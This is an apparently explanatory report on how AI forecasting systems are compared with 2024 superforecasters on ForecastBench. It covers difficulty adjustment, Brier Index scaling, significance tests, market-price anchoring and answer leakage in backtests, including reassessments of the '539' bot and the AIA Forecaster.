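By August 2026, 57 of the 90 market questions in the human set had resolved. The AI systems now at the top of the leaderboard had answered none of them, because those systems did not exist in July 2024. Comparing raw Brier scores would favour whichever side had the easier questions, so the institute corrects each score for difficulty, which can introduce adjustment error.

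For market questions, the institute measures difficulty by the Brier score of the platform's own price on the day the forecasts were due. It subtracts that from the forecaster's Brier score. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, repeated the calculation with the institute's published data and code. On the 57 resolved questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so the adjusted score is

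0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173

A negative number means that the forecaster beat the price, and copying the due-date price would score exactly zero.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model. The model treats each Brier score as the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and random noise, and finds the effects that best fit all the scores. The institute can then compare two forecasters who answered none of the same questions through others who share questions with both.

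Suppose the superforecasters score 0.12 on a 2024 round and an older model scores 0.16. On a later round, the older model scores 0.20 and a newer model scores 0.17. The older model was 0.04 worse than the superforecasters and the newer model was 0.03 better than the older one, so the newer model is estimated to be 0.01 worse than the superforecasters. Real comparisons use such chains. When GPT-4.5 was the best AI model on the leaderboard in October 2025, Bastani and colleagues acknowledged that its comparison with the superforecasters was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

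Each link in a chain adds noise, so four independent links with a standard error of 0.005 each give a combined standard error of 0.010. The method also works only if the linking model is as accurate on the later round as on the earlier one, but a language model's knowledge goes out of date. If the older model in the example had lost 0.01 of accuracy because its knowledge was outdated, the later round would look harder than it was, and the true gap would be 0.02 instead of 0.01. The institute limits this problem by dropping models from the difficulty estimate when they are more than a year past their training cutoff. Any loss of accuracy within that year would still favour newer AI systems over the 2024 forecasters.

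The institute checked its method on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. According to Dominus, the ranking by difficulty-adjusted score had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. The correlation was 0.81 for Metaculus's peer score, which compares each forecaster with the others on the same question, 0.78 for a score that measures improvement on a reference forecast, and 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score.

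The simulation is good evidence that adjusting for difficulty is better than not adjusting. It is weaker evidence about the order of closely matched entries at the top, because a correlation across the whole field mostly depends on how well the method separates good forecasters from poor ones. Two top entries could swap places with almost no effect on the correlation.

On market questions, the adjustment also assumes that a forecaster's edge over the price is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus tested this on 423,396 resolved forecasts and found that it is not. When the market's Brier score was higher on one question than on another, the average forecaster's score was higher by only about two thirds as much. Subtracting the full difference therefore overstates the performance of anyone whose questions were hard for the market. The superforecasters' questions were harder than average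 for the market, which scored 0.1003 on them and 0.0769 on the whole pool. Taken at face value, the two-thirds figure would explain about 0.008 of the superforecasters' 0.0173 lead over the price.

A more careful check by Dominus mostly removes that worry. A question's Brier score depends on luck in the outcome as well as on how uncertain the question looked beforehand, so Dominus grouped questions by how far their price was from 50%, which was known in advance. The average forecaster's edge still varied by 0.035 between the extreme groups, but it varied by only 0.013 for forecasters who at least roughly matched the market. With the smaller figure, the human question mix shifts the superforecasters' expected score by only 0.0006, slightly to their disadvantage.

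Another assumption, that market prices were as accurate in 2024 as in 2026, is harder to check. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, the superforecasters' lead over the price was easier to achieve than the same lead would be today.

### Why the superforecasters' published score fell

The leaderboard doesn't display the adjusted score directly. The institute first adds an anchor, which is the market's average Brier score over all the resolved market questions in the pool. This puts the result back on the scale of an ordinary Brier score. It then converts the result to the Brier Index. In August 2026 the anchor was 0.0769, so the superforecasters' market score was

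−0.0173 + 0.0769 = 0.0596

100 × (1 − √0.0596) ≈ 75.6

*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, explains how to read such a number. A forecaster who gave 75.6% to everything that happened and 24.4% to everything that didn't would score 75.6. The index is not the percentage of questions the forecaster got right, since someone who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to every event that didn't would be on the right side of 50% every time but score only 51.

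In April 2026 the same superforecasters had a market score of 80.3. It fell by 4.7 points in four months, although no forecasts had changed and a market question's difficulty is fixed once it resolves. The score fell because the anchor had risen by 37%, as the newly resolved questions were harder for the market. The table shows the effect on the superforecasters and the best AI system on each date. Good Judgment reported the April index figures, and the AI system's adjusted score for that month follows from them.

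| Market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Superforecasters, adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Superforecasters, published index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Best AI system, adjusted score | about +0.002 | −0.0220 |
| Best AI system, published index | 75.8 | 76.6 |

The human score did not change and the best AI system's adjusted score improved by about 0.024, but on the index humans appear to have become much worse while AI barely improved. If the anchor had stayed at its August value, the best AI system's index would have risen from about 71.8 to 76.6.

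Every forecaster gets the same anchor, so it affects the size of the gaps between index scores but not the market ranking on any given day. At the superforecasters' level, a Brier difference of 0.01 corresponded to about 2.5 index points in April and about 2.0 in August. Readers can therefore compare index scores from the same day but not from different months.

The choice of scale also affects projections. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues fitted a straight line to past Brier scores and projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026. Kučinskas and colleagues later got March 2027 with the same approach, and May 2027 when they fitted the line to the Brier Index instead. A trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other, and with only about two years of data, they couldn't tell which scale gave the straighter trend. The institute announced likely parity in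 July 2026, earlier than all three projections.

Because of the square root, the index is also not strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster can sometimes expect a higher score by exaggerating. On a single question with a true chance of 70%, an honest forecaster has an expected index of 58, while one who says 100% expects 70. The incentive to exaggerate nearly vanishes over hundreds of questions, because luck then has little effect on the average Brier score and the index follows it closely. Kučinskas and colleagues wrote that the index was strictly proper, as the Brier score is, but a reader spotted the error and the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged it. The institute published an addendum explaining why the rankings are unaffected.

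### What the July p-values can show

Developers can give the systems they enter in the ForecastBench tournament any tools they like. The system from the company Cassi breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. In July it was the highest-ranked AI system and had become the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

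The parity claim is about the overall score. The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters and reported one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.15 and 0.16 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. In its post, the institute called these systems "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. It cautioned that the human forecasts dated from 2024, that extrapolation from them grows less reliable over time, and that scores could shift as more questions resolved. It also noted that many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially, which it took as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

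A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The result is compatible with equal accuracy, but may also be compatible with a sizeable difference.

The market questions show roughly how large the error from question sampling is. Dominus redrew each forecaster's questions at random 2,000 times to see how much the average moved. The 95% interval for the adjusted score was −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi and −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters. Those widths imply a standard error of about 0.009 for each. Because the two sides answered different questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0124.

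Cassi's lead was 0.0047, with a 95% interval from a Cassi lead of 0.029 to a superforecaster lead of 0.020. A superforecaster lead of 0.020 would equal the overall gap in October 2025, when Bastani and colleagues concluded that superforecasters still outperformed every model.

With that standard error, a one-sided test at the usual 5% level would often miss a real human advantage:

| True superforecaster lead on market questions | Chance that the test detects it |
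|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20% |
| 0.02 | 49% |
| 0.03 | 78% |
| 0.04 | 94% |

The institute's own tests are probably more sensitive, because the overall score also uses the superforecasters' 521 dataset results. But the 57 market results still account for half of the human score.

One surprise can matter a great deal in a sample of 57. Suppose a market price is 10% and a forecaster says 15%. If the event happens, the forecaster beats the price by 0.0875. If it doesn't, the forecaster loses by 0.0125. One such event therefore offsets the losses on seven similar questions where the event doesn't happen.

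Earlier tests could detect smaller differences because everyone answered the same questions. In the 2024 results, the 95% intervals for the superforecasters (0.076 to 0.116) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.099 to 0.146) overlapped, yet the p-value for the difference was below 0.001. When both sides answer the same question, a surprising outcome worsens both scores, and most of that effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Current AI systems share no questions with the superforecasters, so this cancellation doesn't occur, and overlapping intervals are as consistent with a modest human lead as with parity.

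To show that two forecasters are equally good, a tester must choose beforehand the largest gap that doesn't matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference between them stays within that limit in either direction. If the limit were 0.01, the interval for Cassi and the superforecasters would have to shrink to about two fifths of its present width. This would take roughly six times as many resolved market questions for both, or about 340 for the superforecasters.

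Repeated attempts also make a lucky success more likely. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses an institute survey from February 2026 in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's human score by 2028. One respondent warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". If ten equally good systems had independent errors, with a standard error of 0.009 each, the best-scoring one would look about 0.014 better than it really is, which is three times Cassi's lead. Real systems answer many of the same questions, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller.

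Luck in one entry can't explain all the July results, though. Seventeen submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the institute's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and includes systems after about ten days. The shared human baseline is a more serious concern. Every AI system is compared with the same superforecaster score, so if the difficulty adjustment sets that score too low, all the systems move ahead together, much as several polls err together when they all miss the same group of voters.

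Later accounts have been less cautious. In November 2026 Alexander cited the July post as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. Metaculus interpreted a similar result more carefully. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported a p-value of 0.935 for the comparison between a bot team and a current team of professionals, and concluded that there was too little evidence to confirm that the professionals were ahead.

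### A 2024 baseline for 2026 systems

Good Judgment's main objection to the July claim is that it compares steadily improving AI systems with a human baseline from two years earlier. That baseline is adequate for claiming that AI in 2026 forecasts as well as 39 superforecasters did in July 2024, as long as the difficulty adjustment works. If the claim is about superforecasters today, the baseline covers the wrong period, and the error depends on how much they have changed since then.

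Superforecasters may well have changed how they work. Bastani and colleagues noted that superforecasters might become more accurate by using language models, and Good Judgment says it now uses AI throughout its work while keeping people involved in client forecasts. The organizers of a new round would have to decide whether the humans may use AI. The test would then compare AI either with people who use AI or with people working in a way that some professionals have already given up.

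Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) provides a little evidence on superforecasters' current accuracy. It compares their forecasts for 16 US Senate races with Polymarket prices on the day before the election. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086 and the market's was 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. The 0.015 lead is close to the 0.0173 from the 2024 survey.

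But this is Good Judgment's analysis of its own product, and it covers one night on which many races depended on the same national mood. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. His win accounts for about 0.006 of the superforecasters' lead. If he had lost, the lead would have been about 0.004.

Good Judgment also objects that superforecasters normally work in teams, discussing and revising their forecasts as news arrives, and that the 2024 survey left this out. It cites randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project, the research programme behind the company, in which teams consistently beat individuals. The group stage partly answers this objection, but a few days of discussion among people with separate assignments is less than a standing team provides.

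The argument about revising forecasts is weaker. ForecastBench asks both sides for a single forecast by a deadline, so the rule doesn't directly favour AI. Allowing revisions might help the superforecasters, but an AI system can easily redo every forecast daily. The existing scores can't show which side would gain more.

The autumn round could achieve more than Good Judgment suggested when it warned that a round like the last one would "merely reset the clock". Superforecasters and current AI systems could answer the same questions on the same day, so the institute could compare them directly, without chains of older models or an assumption about markets two years apart. The tests would also be more sensitive, as they were in 2024. However, these benefits would apply only to AI systems that entered that round, and later systems would need the difficulty adjustment again.

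## When forecasters are shown the market price

Panel surveys interview the same people year after year, and some interviewers read out a respondent's previous answer before asking the question again. The reminder stops people from reporting changes that never happened, but some respondents then confirm the old answer when their situation has changed. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for this pull towards a number one has just seen. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

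For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the probability on the source platform, recorded when the institute compiled the question set, about ten days before forecasts were due. The people in the 2024 survey saw this price, and so do many AI systems. Such prices are usually good forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* described an analysis, published in October 2026, of about one million resolved questions on four platforms. Crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, although they were systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects.

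A forecaster who repeats a good price gets a good score, so the score reflects both the forecaster's foresight and the market's accuracy. In survey terms this is measurement error, and the two are hard to separate afterwards.

### What the price is worth

The institute noticed the problem in autumn 2025, when GPT-4.5 led all AI models on market questions even though several newer models had joined the leaderboard. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, so the prices accounted for almost 99% of the variation in the forecasts. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. They called relying on the price a shortcut that reveals little about the model's abilities. A model with web access could have taken a better shortcut by looking up a newer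 price, because the one in the prompt was ten days old.

ForecastBench also runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without it. Dominus compared 2,916 of these pairs from 30 runs. Seeing the price raised the Brier Index by a median of 15.66 points per run, and 29 of the 30 runs improved. The median score was 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% to every question, and 68.1 with it. That is equivalent to a drop in Brier score from about 0.235 to about 0.102.

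The gain was smaller in the first round, in July 2024. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, compared 46 pairs from that round, covering 17 models. All 17 improved, but the median improvement in the Brier score was only 0.033. (Vaticinus develops forecasting systems, so it has a commercial interest in how they score on benchmarks.) Neither analysis explains the difference between rounds. One possible reason is that the later rounds include many models whose training ended long before the events in question, which would make a recent price more useful.

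Models that see only the question can forecast slightly better than guessing the average Yes rate. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without market prices or web search. On questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Guessing the average Yes rate for every question would have scored about 0.216. Because the test did not include market prices, it can't show how far the models were from the market.

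### The score for copying

The leaderboard would be easier to read if it showed what a forecaster gets for submitting the shown price unchanged. Dominus calculated this score. On 3,175 resolved market questions, the shown price had a Brier score of 0.0843, while the price on the day forecasts were due scored 0.0767. Ten days of news had therefore improved the price by 0.0076. ForecastBench measures difficulty by the due-date price, so a copier of the shown price would get an adjusted score of +0.0076. Adding the August anchor of 0.0769 and converting to the index gives

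100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) ≈ 70.9

The table compares this score, which Dominus gives as 70.93, with others from August 2026.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Anyone submitting the shown price | 70.9 |
| Anyone submitting the due-date price | 72.3 |
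| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

When shown the market price, the institute's own models made worse forecasts on average than they would have by repeating it. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 scored no better than the shown price.

The table also affects how to interpret a high score. A model with a market score of 70 may look far better than one with 52, but the whole difference could come from the market price in the prompt.

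### Who beats the market

An index above 70.9 could still be due to luck, so Dominus also tested whether each entry's average differed from the market's by more than chance would explain. The test covered 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. With so many tests, a few entries will appear to beat the market even if none really does. Dominus corrected for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of findings that are false, here to 5%.

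The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p ≤ 0.05 × k / 527

where *k* is its position in the list. Every entry up to that position counts as a finding. Dominus ran the procedure once for entries that did worse than the market and once for entries that did better. It found 442 that did worse and none that did better.

Cassi had the smallest p-value for beating the market, 0.004, followed by the superforecasters with 0.017. After correction for multiple comparisons, a lone winner would have needed a p-value below 0.0001, and 0.004 would have been enough only if at least 43 entries had p-values that low. Dominus notes that about 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market. If all of them were exactly as good as the market, about two would look significantly better by luck on an uncorrected test, and two did.

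The fact that no entry passed is weaker evidence against the entries than it sounds, for two reasons. First, Dominus calculated the p-values by redrawing each entry's questions 2,000 times, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.0005. At least six entries would have had to reach that minimum before any could pass, so the test could not have identified a lone excellent forecaster. Second, Dominus describes the entries as failing to beat the price they were shown, but the test used the due-date price, which reflected ten more days of news. An entry that copied the shown price exactly would be expected to lose this test by 0.0076. Some of the 442 may therefore have done as well as the shown price, though the large majority of leaderboard entries did worse than a copy of it would have.

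Dominus considers Cassi and the superforecasters separately, using their uncorrected p-values, because other people had named them before the analysis. The institute's July post had singled out Cassi, and Good Judgment's reply had defended the superforecasters. Someone who tests one forecaster chosen in advance doesn't need to correct for the other 526.

The argument works better for the superforecasters, because Karger and colleagues made them the human standard in 2024, before any of the questions had resolved. The institute, by contrast, named Cassi because it had ranked above the superforecasters on largely the same market results that Dominus tested later, so any luck in those results could count twice. A fairer test would use only questions that resolved after the July post.

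### Why resemblance does not prove copying

Many entries look like copies of the market. Among 531 sets of forecasts, Dominus found 77 whose correlation with the market price was above 0.95, including nine above 0.99. One anonymous entry in the top 30, listed on the leaderboard as red-lizard, was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts.

However, about half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Any sensible forecaster will be close to the market on those, whether or not they have seen the price. The share of forecasts counted as "copied" also rises steeply if the allowed gap is slightly wider than half a point.

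Even a true match might occur because a system repeated the price it was shown, looked up the current one or read the same news as the traders. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, so nobody can tell from the scores which of these happened. The paired runs can identify the effect of the price because only the price differs between them, but no such pairs exist for Cassi or any other outside system.

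Copying the market price can also be right if the market is well informed and the forecaster has nothing to add. A high correlation with the price then indicates that the forecaster recognises the limits of its own knowledge, but it is not evidence that the forecaster can predict well without the market.

### Scoring open questions against the crowd

The original ForecastBench rules used the market price both as a hint to forecasters and to score their forecasts. If a market question was still open, Karger and colleagues scored each forecast by its squared distance from the latest crowd price. They reasoned that prices move towards the truth as the deadline approaches, and the rule let them score every question at once.

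The drawback is that the rule rewards agreement with the crowd. Suppose the price stays at 30% while the true chance is 50%, and a forecaster correctly says 50%. While the question is open, the forecaster's penalty is (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04, and someone who copies the price has a penalty of zero. Once the question has resolved, the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 and the copier's is 0.29. The rule therefore ranks the copier above the better forecaster until the outcome is known. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warned in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a system could trivially match this standard by retrieving the latest price.

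The leaderboard no longer seems to work this way. Dominus reproduced the superforecasters' published market score using only their resolved questions, without the 33 still open. The difficulty values of 2,987 market questions also did not change over five days in August, whereas values based on open questions would have moved with the prices. This evidence covers the tournament leaderboard, which the parity claim is based on.

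Another of the original rules favored the market price even more. If a model failed to answer a market question, the software filled the gap with the crowd's forecast on the due date. A model that crashed on every market question would have scored better on them than most models that answered. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that some might find the rule too generous, but they wanted to remove the advantage of scraping the market websites. They also reported that the top models answered every question. By August 2026, according to Dominus, entries needed forecasts for 95% of questions to appear on the leaderboard, and the software filled gaps with a forecast of 50%.

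### Measuring the edge over the crowd

Paleka and colleagues argue that claiming AI matches a crowd of human forecasters is circular if the AI got its forecasts from that crowd. Taking the price out of the prompt doesn't solve this, because prices also reach models through training data and search engines. They cite a question on the platform Manifold about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it, and explaining their bets, since May 2023.

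Human forecasters see the crowd's forecast too, but their rewards depend on beating it. Paleka and colleagues therefore propose that benchmarks measure how much better a system forecasts than the crowd. Organisers could then show everyone the market price, since copying it would earn no credit.

Vaticinus Research points out that the market's Brier score on a question is the same for every forecaster, so subtracting it cannot change the ranking of forecasters who answer the same questions. If the market scores 0.08 and two models score 0.09 and 0.10, their edges over the market are −0.01 and −0.02, and the better model is still ahead. Subtracting the market's score can change the ranking only when forecasters answer different questions, and then it corrects for question difficulty, which ForecastBench already does.

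The edge does have a meaningful zero, which marks a score equal to the market's. In the July 2024 round, the market price had a Brier score of 0.069 and beat all 130 AI configurations. The best of them, GPT-4o with the price in its prompt, scored 0.100, and 14 of the top 15 had received the price. Ranking the configurations by edge would have left their order unchanged, but all 130 edges would have been negative.

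Neither the Brier score nor the edge shows whether a forecaster has information that the market price doesn't reflect. Suppose the market typically misses the true chance by 10 percentage points, and two AI systems each miss it by 12. The two systems have the same Brier score and the same edge. The first works independently, so its errors are unrelated to the market's. The second copies the price and adds random noise. Averaging the first system's forecast with the price reduces the typical miss to about 7.8 points. Averaging the second system's forecast with the price gives 10.5, which is worse than using the price alone.

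At least one AI system has shown this kind of value. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (*AIA Forecaster*, 2025) tested their system on 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market. It was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining its forecasts with the prices gave more accurate forecasts than the prices alone. It was also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, whose questions Alur and colleagues considered much easier.

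Vaticinus tried to measure the same quality for every model on ForecastBench. It fitted a logistic regression that predicts outcomes from the price, then added the forecaster's probability and measured how much better the second version fitted:

ΔLL = (log-likelihood with price and forecast − log-likelihood with price alone) / N

A gain of 0.01 means that the fitted model gives about 1% more probability, on average, to what actually happened. Adding even a useless variable improves the fit a little by chance, with an expected gain of 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of forecasts. Vaticinus subtracted this amount. The correction is about 0.018 for a person who answered 28 questions, compared with 0.002 for a model with 250 answers.

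The models' average gain was about 0.001 over 25 rounds between July 2024 and May 2026, and newer models did no better than older ones. The gain was about 0.09 for 23 superforecasters in the 2024 survey. On the 56 questions the superforecasters answered, the models' gain was slightly negative and the gap between the groups was 0.087. The size of that gap is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177.

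Some of the human gain may come from newer information. Vaticinus reports a Brier score of 0.131 for the market on the superforecasters' 56 questions, while Dominus reports 0.100 for the due-date price on 57. The gap suggests that Vaticinus compared the superforecasters with the older price. On these figures, their lead over the market shrinks from 0.044 to 0.017 when the market price reflects ten more days of news. The superforecasters worked during those days and could follow events, whereas most of the institute's own models had no access to news.

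The near-zero result for models is also better evidence about language models reading a question and a price than about systems like Cassi. Outside systems that search the web had a higher average gain of 0.004, but Vaticinus found that it disappeared without their best round.

### Interest rates

Interest-rate decisions are a natural place to look for an edge over the market, because futures markets price them closely. In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's decisions since November 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, summarised the results in its reply to the parity claim. The AI did about as well as the market. In explaining its April 2026 forecast, the AI said it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and the newspaper concluded that the AI could not yet see where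 the market was wrong.

According to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* summarises an earlier Financial Times article that found superforecasters 30% more accurate on average than futures in 2024 and 2025.

The AI's reliance on trackers shows that a system can anchor on a price that nobody put in its prompt. The accuracy comparison is weaker evidence, since the Federal Reserve meets eight times a year and the test covered only about 14 decisions. Good Judgment's main example is September 2025, when superforecasters held at 100% for a rate cut while the market was in the low 90s. If the market was at 92%, their extra confidence improved their Brier score by 0.006, but it would have worsened the score by 0.154 if there had been no cut. Going from 92% to 100% improves the average score only if the forecaster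 is right more than 96% of the time, which one correct call can't establish.

Good Judgment also argues that an AI anchored to market trackers will follow the market even when the market overreacts. That describes the system in the test, but a developer could build one that starts from the market price, as superforecasters do, and learns when to depart from it.

### The case for showing prices

Superforecasters' written reasons in the 2024 survey show how they used the market price. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Another reported moving their forecast towards that of a more confident crowd. An analyst who ignored a relevant market price would be worse at the job, and a test that hid the price would measure a skill forecasters don't use when a market exists.

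It is also hard to keep models from seeing the price. Bastani and colleagues noted that models might start searching for relevant markets without being told to. A benchmark that bans prices would then favour the systems that found them anyway, and showing the price to every system avoids this.

But decision makers often need forecasts on questions for which no market exists, and a model's score when it is shown the market price is weak evidence of how well it would forecast those. The institute has kept a separate "baseline" leaderboard for models without prices or tools. In autumn 2025, the best models' Brier scores on market questions were improving by 0.036 a year on the baseline leaderboard and by 0.015 a year on the tournament leaderboard, so copying had hidden more than half of the progress. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline leaderboard, which is its main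 public record of how models do on market questions without help.

No equivalent record exists for people. Every superforecaster in the 2024 survey had the market price, so nobody knows how much it contributed to their score on market questions, or whether they would still lead AI systems without it. Survey researchers answer such questions with a split ballot, which gives a random half of respondents a different version of the questionnaire. In its next superforecaster round, the institute could hide the price from a random half of the forecasters on each question.

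## Tests on events that have already happened

Forecasts of next year's events can't be scored for a year, so researchers who want results sooner run a backtest. They choose a past date, limit the AI system to information from before that date, and ask about events whose outcomes are now known. They can score the forecasts as soon as the system finishes, and they can use a large sample. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, used 1,417 past questions to show that one version of Google's Gemini model beat its predecessor by 0.009 in Brier score, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.016. Researchers can also repeat a backtest under the same conditions, which is impossible in a live test because the web changes every day.

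The drawback is that the answers are already public. A current model names Argentina as the winner of the 2022 World Cup with near certainty because it recalls the result instead of forecasting it. In the survey framework, this leakage is measurement error. It distorts only the AI's score in a comparison with people, because the human forecasts were made before the event.

### How the answers get in

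Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish leakage through a model's training data from leakage through the material it receives when it makes a forecast. A model's training text stops at a date called its knowledge cutoff, and questions about events before that date may test memory. But developers publish cutoffs to warn users about stale answers, and the dates are not exact enough to guarantee that the training data excludes later events.

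Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model responded that it had no information about a meeting, which fit its official cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They note that in October the press had already discussed a possible November visit, so the date may have been a guess. They suggest using only questions from several months after the stated cutoff, or from after the model's release. Few questions are recent enough to test the newest models this way, and those questions cover only short periods.

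Systems that search the web can also find the answer there. Search engines let users exclude pages published after a chosen date, but the dates they list for pages are often wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to pages dated January to September. One result, dated 14 January, mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

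Publishers also edit pages without changing the date. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur and colleagues ran a search with a cutoff of July 2024 for the shares of the company Tapestry. The search service returned the price from July 2025, taken from a live display on the page. In another search with the same cutoff, a Wikipedia article revealed a chess player's rating in December 2024.

Search rankings can leak later information even when the pages themselves haven't been edited. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020 and found pages about US politics near the top, although the date had no special link to politics until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Discarding pages that reveal the outcome doesn't fully solve the problem, because this removes articles that pointed to the wrong outcome and were later corrected, but keeps articles that were right from the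 start. The remaining articles then favour the true outcome more than the original set did.

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) measured how common such leaks are. Google's date filter let through at least one page with major information from after the cutoff for 71% of 393 questions, and at least one that directly revealed the answer for 41%. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55% of 389 questions. An AI forecaster had a Brier score of 0.24 with leak-free documents, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 0.10 with strongly leaking documents. Leaks were most common for the oldest cutoffs, probably because publishers had more time to update the pages.

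Finally, the fact that a question is in the test can reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine that somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so a backtest run in 2025 could include the question only if the answer was No. Conversely, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" could resolve early only if the answer was Yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by the AI researcher Danny Halawi and co-authors had resolved early, as had at least 10% in another dataset.

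Paleka and colleagues also trained a small language model from 2021 to answer forecasting questions without any news. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time on a set of questions that an AI had written from news articles. The articles mostly reported things that had happened, so the model could infer the answers from the wording. It was right on 55% of questions from Metaculus and 59% from Manifold, where guessing would be right half the time. Researchers can prevent the Queen Elizabeth problem by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date, but this leaves fewer questions.

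### The "539" claim

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine, or 539. Phan, Zeng and colleagues built it on GPT-4o and tested it on 177 Metaculus questions about events after October 2023, which they took to be the model's cutoff (*Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, 2024). The bot searched for articles published before a set date. It was 87.7% accurate, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd.

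The bot's technical report also gave Brier scores. The raw forecasts scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd's 0.0952. The bot moved ahead, to 0.0934, only after its developers rescaled its probabilities with a method called Platt scaling. A common version replaces each probability *p* with

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

If *a* is greater than 1, the formula pushes forecasts away from 50%. With *a* = √3, for example, 60% becomes 67% and 85% becomes 95%. This helps language models because they tend to hedge. It often helps crowds too, because each member has only some of the available information, so the average is too cautious.

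The crowd's forecasts were not rescaled. Rescaling improved the bot's score by 0.0065, and the crowd needed an improvement of only 0.0018 to match it. In survey terms, correcting only one side of a comparison is adjustment error. The lead was also small for a test of 177 questions. If the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the earlier examples, the standard error would be about 0.011, or six times the lead.

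Halawi then ran the bot's published code on 324 new questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, so the bot trailed by 0.054, compared with 0.005 for its raw forecasts in the original test. Halawi also found that GPT-4o had information about Mike Johnson becoming speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, so the supposed cutoff was wrong. A question in the Metaculus dataset was about that event.

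Commenters on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the version of the announcement on the forum LessWrong, also pointed to a leak through search. One searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with a cutoff of 1 October 2023. The top result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from April 2024. The bot's code checked the publication date in each page's metadata, which was also 2022. Because Halawi reused the same search code, the new test may still have overstated the bot's accuracy. However, another commenter wanted someone else to review such a poor result before trusting it, and the new questions were also harder for the crowd.

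### The AIA Forecaster

In November 2025, a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater made a more careful claim about its system, the AIA Forecaster. Several AI agents research a question separately. A supervising agent then looks for disagreements, runs more searches to settle them and produces a single forecast, which the system rescales.

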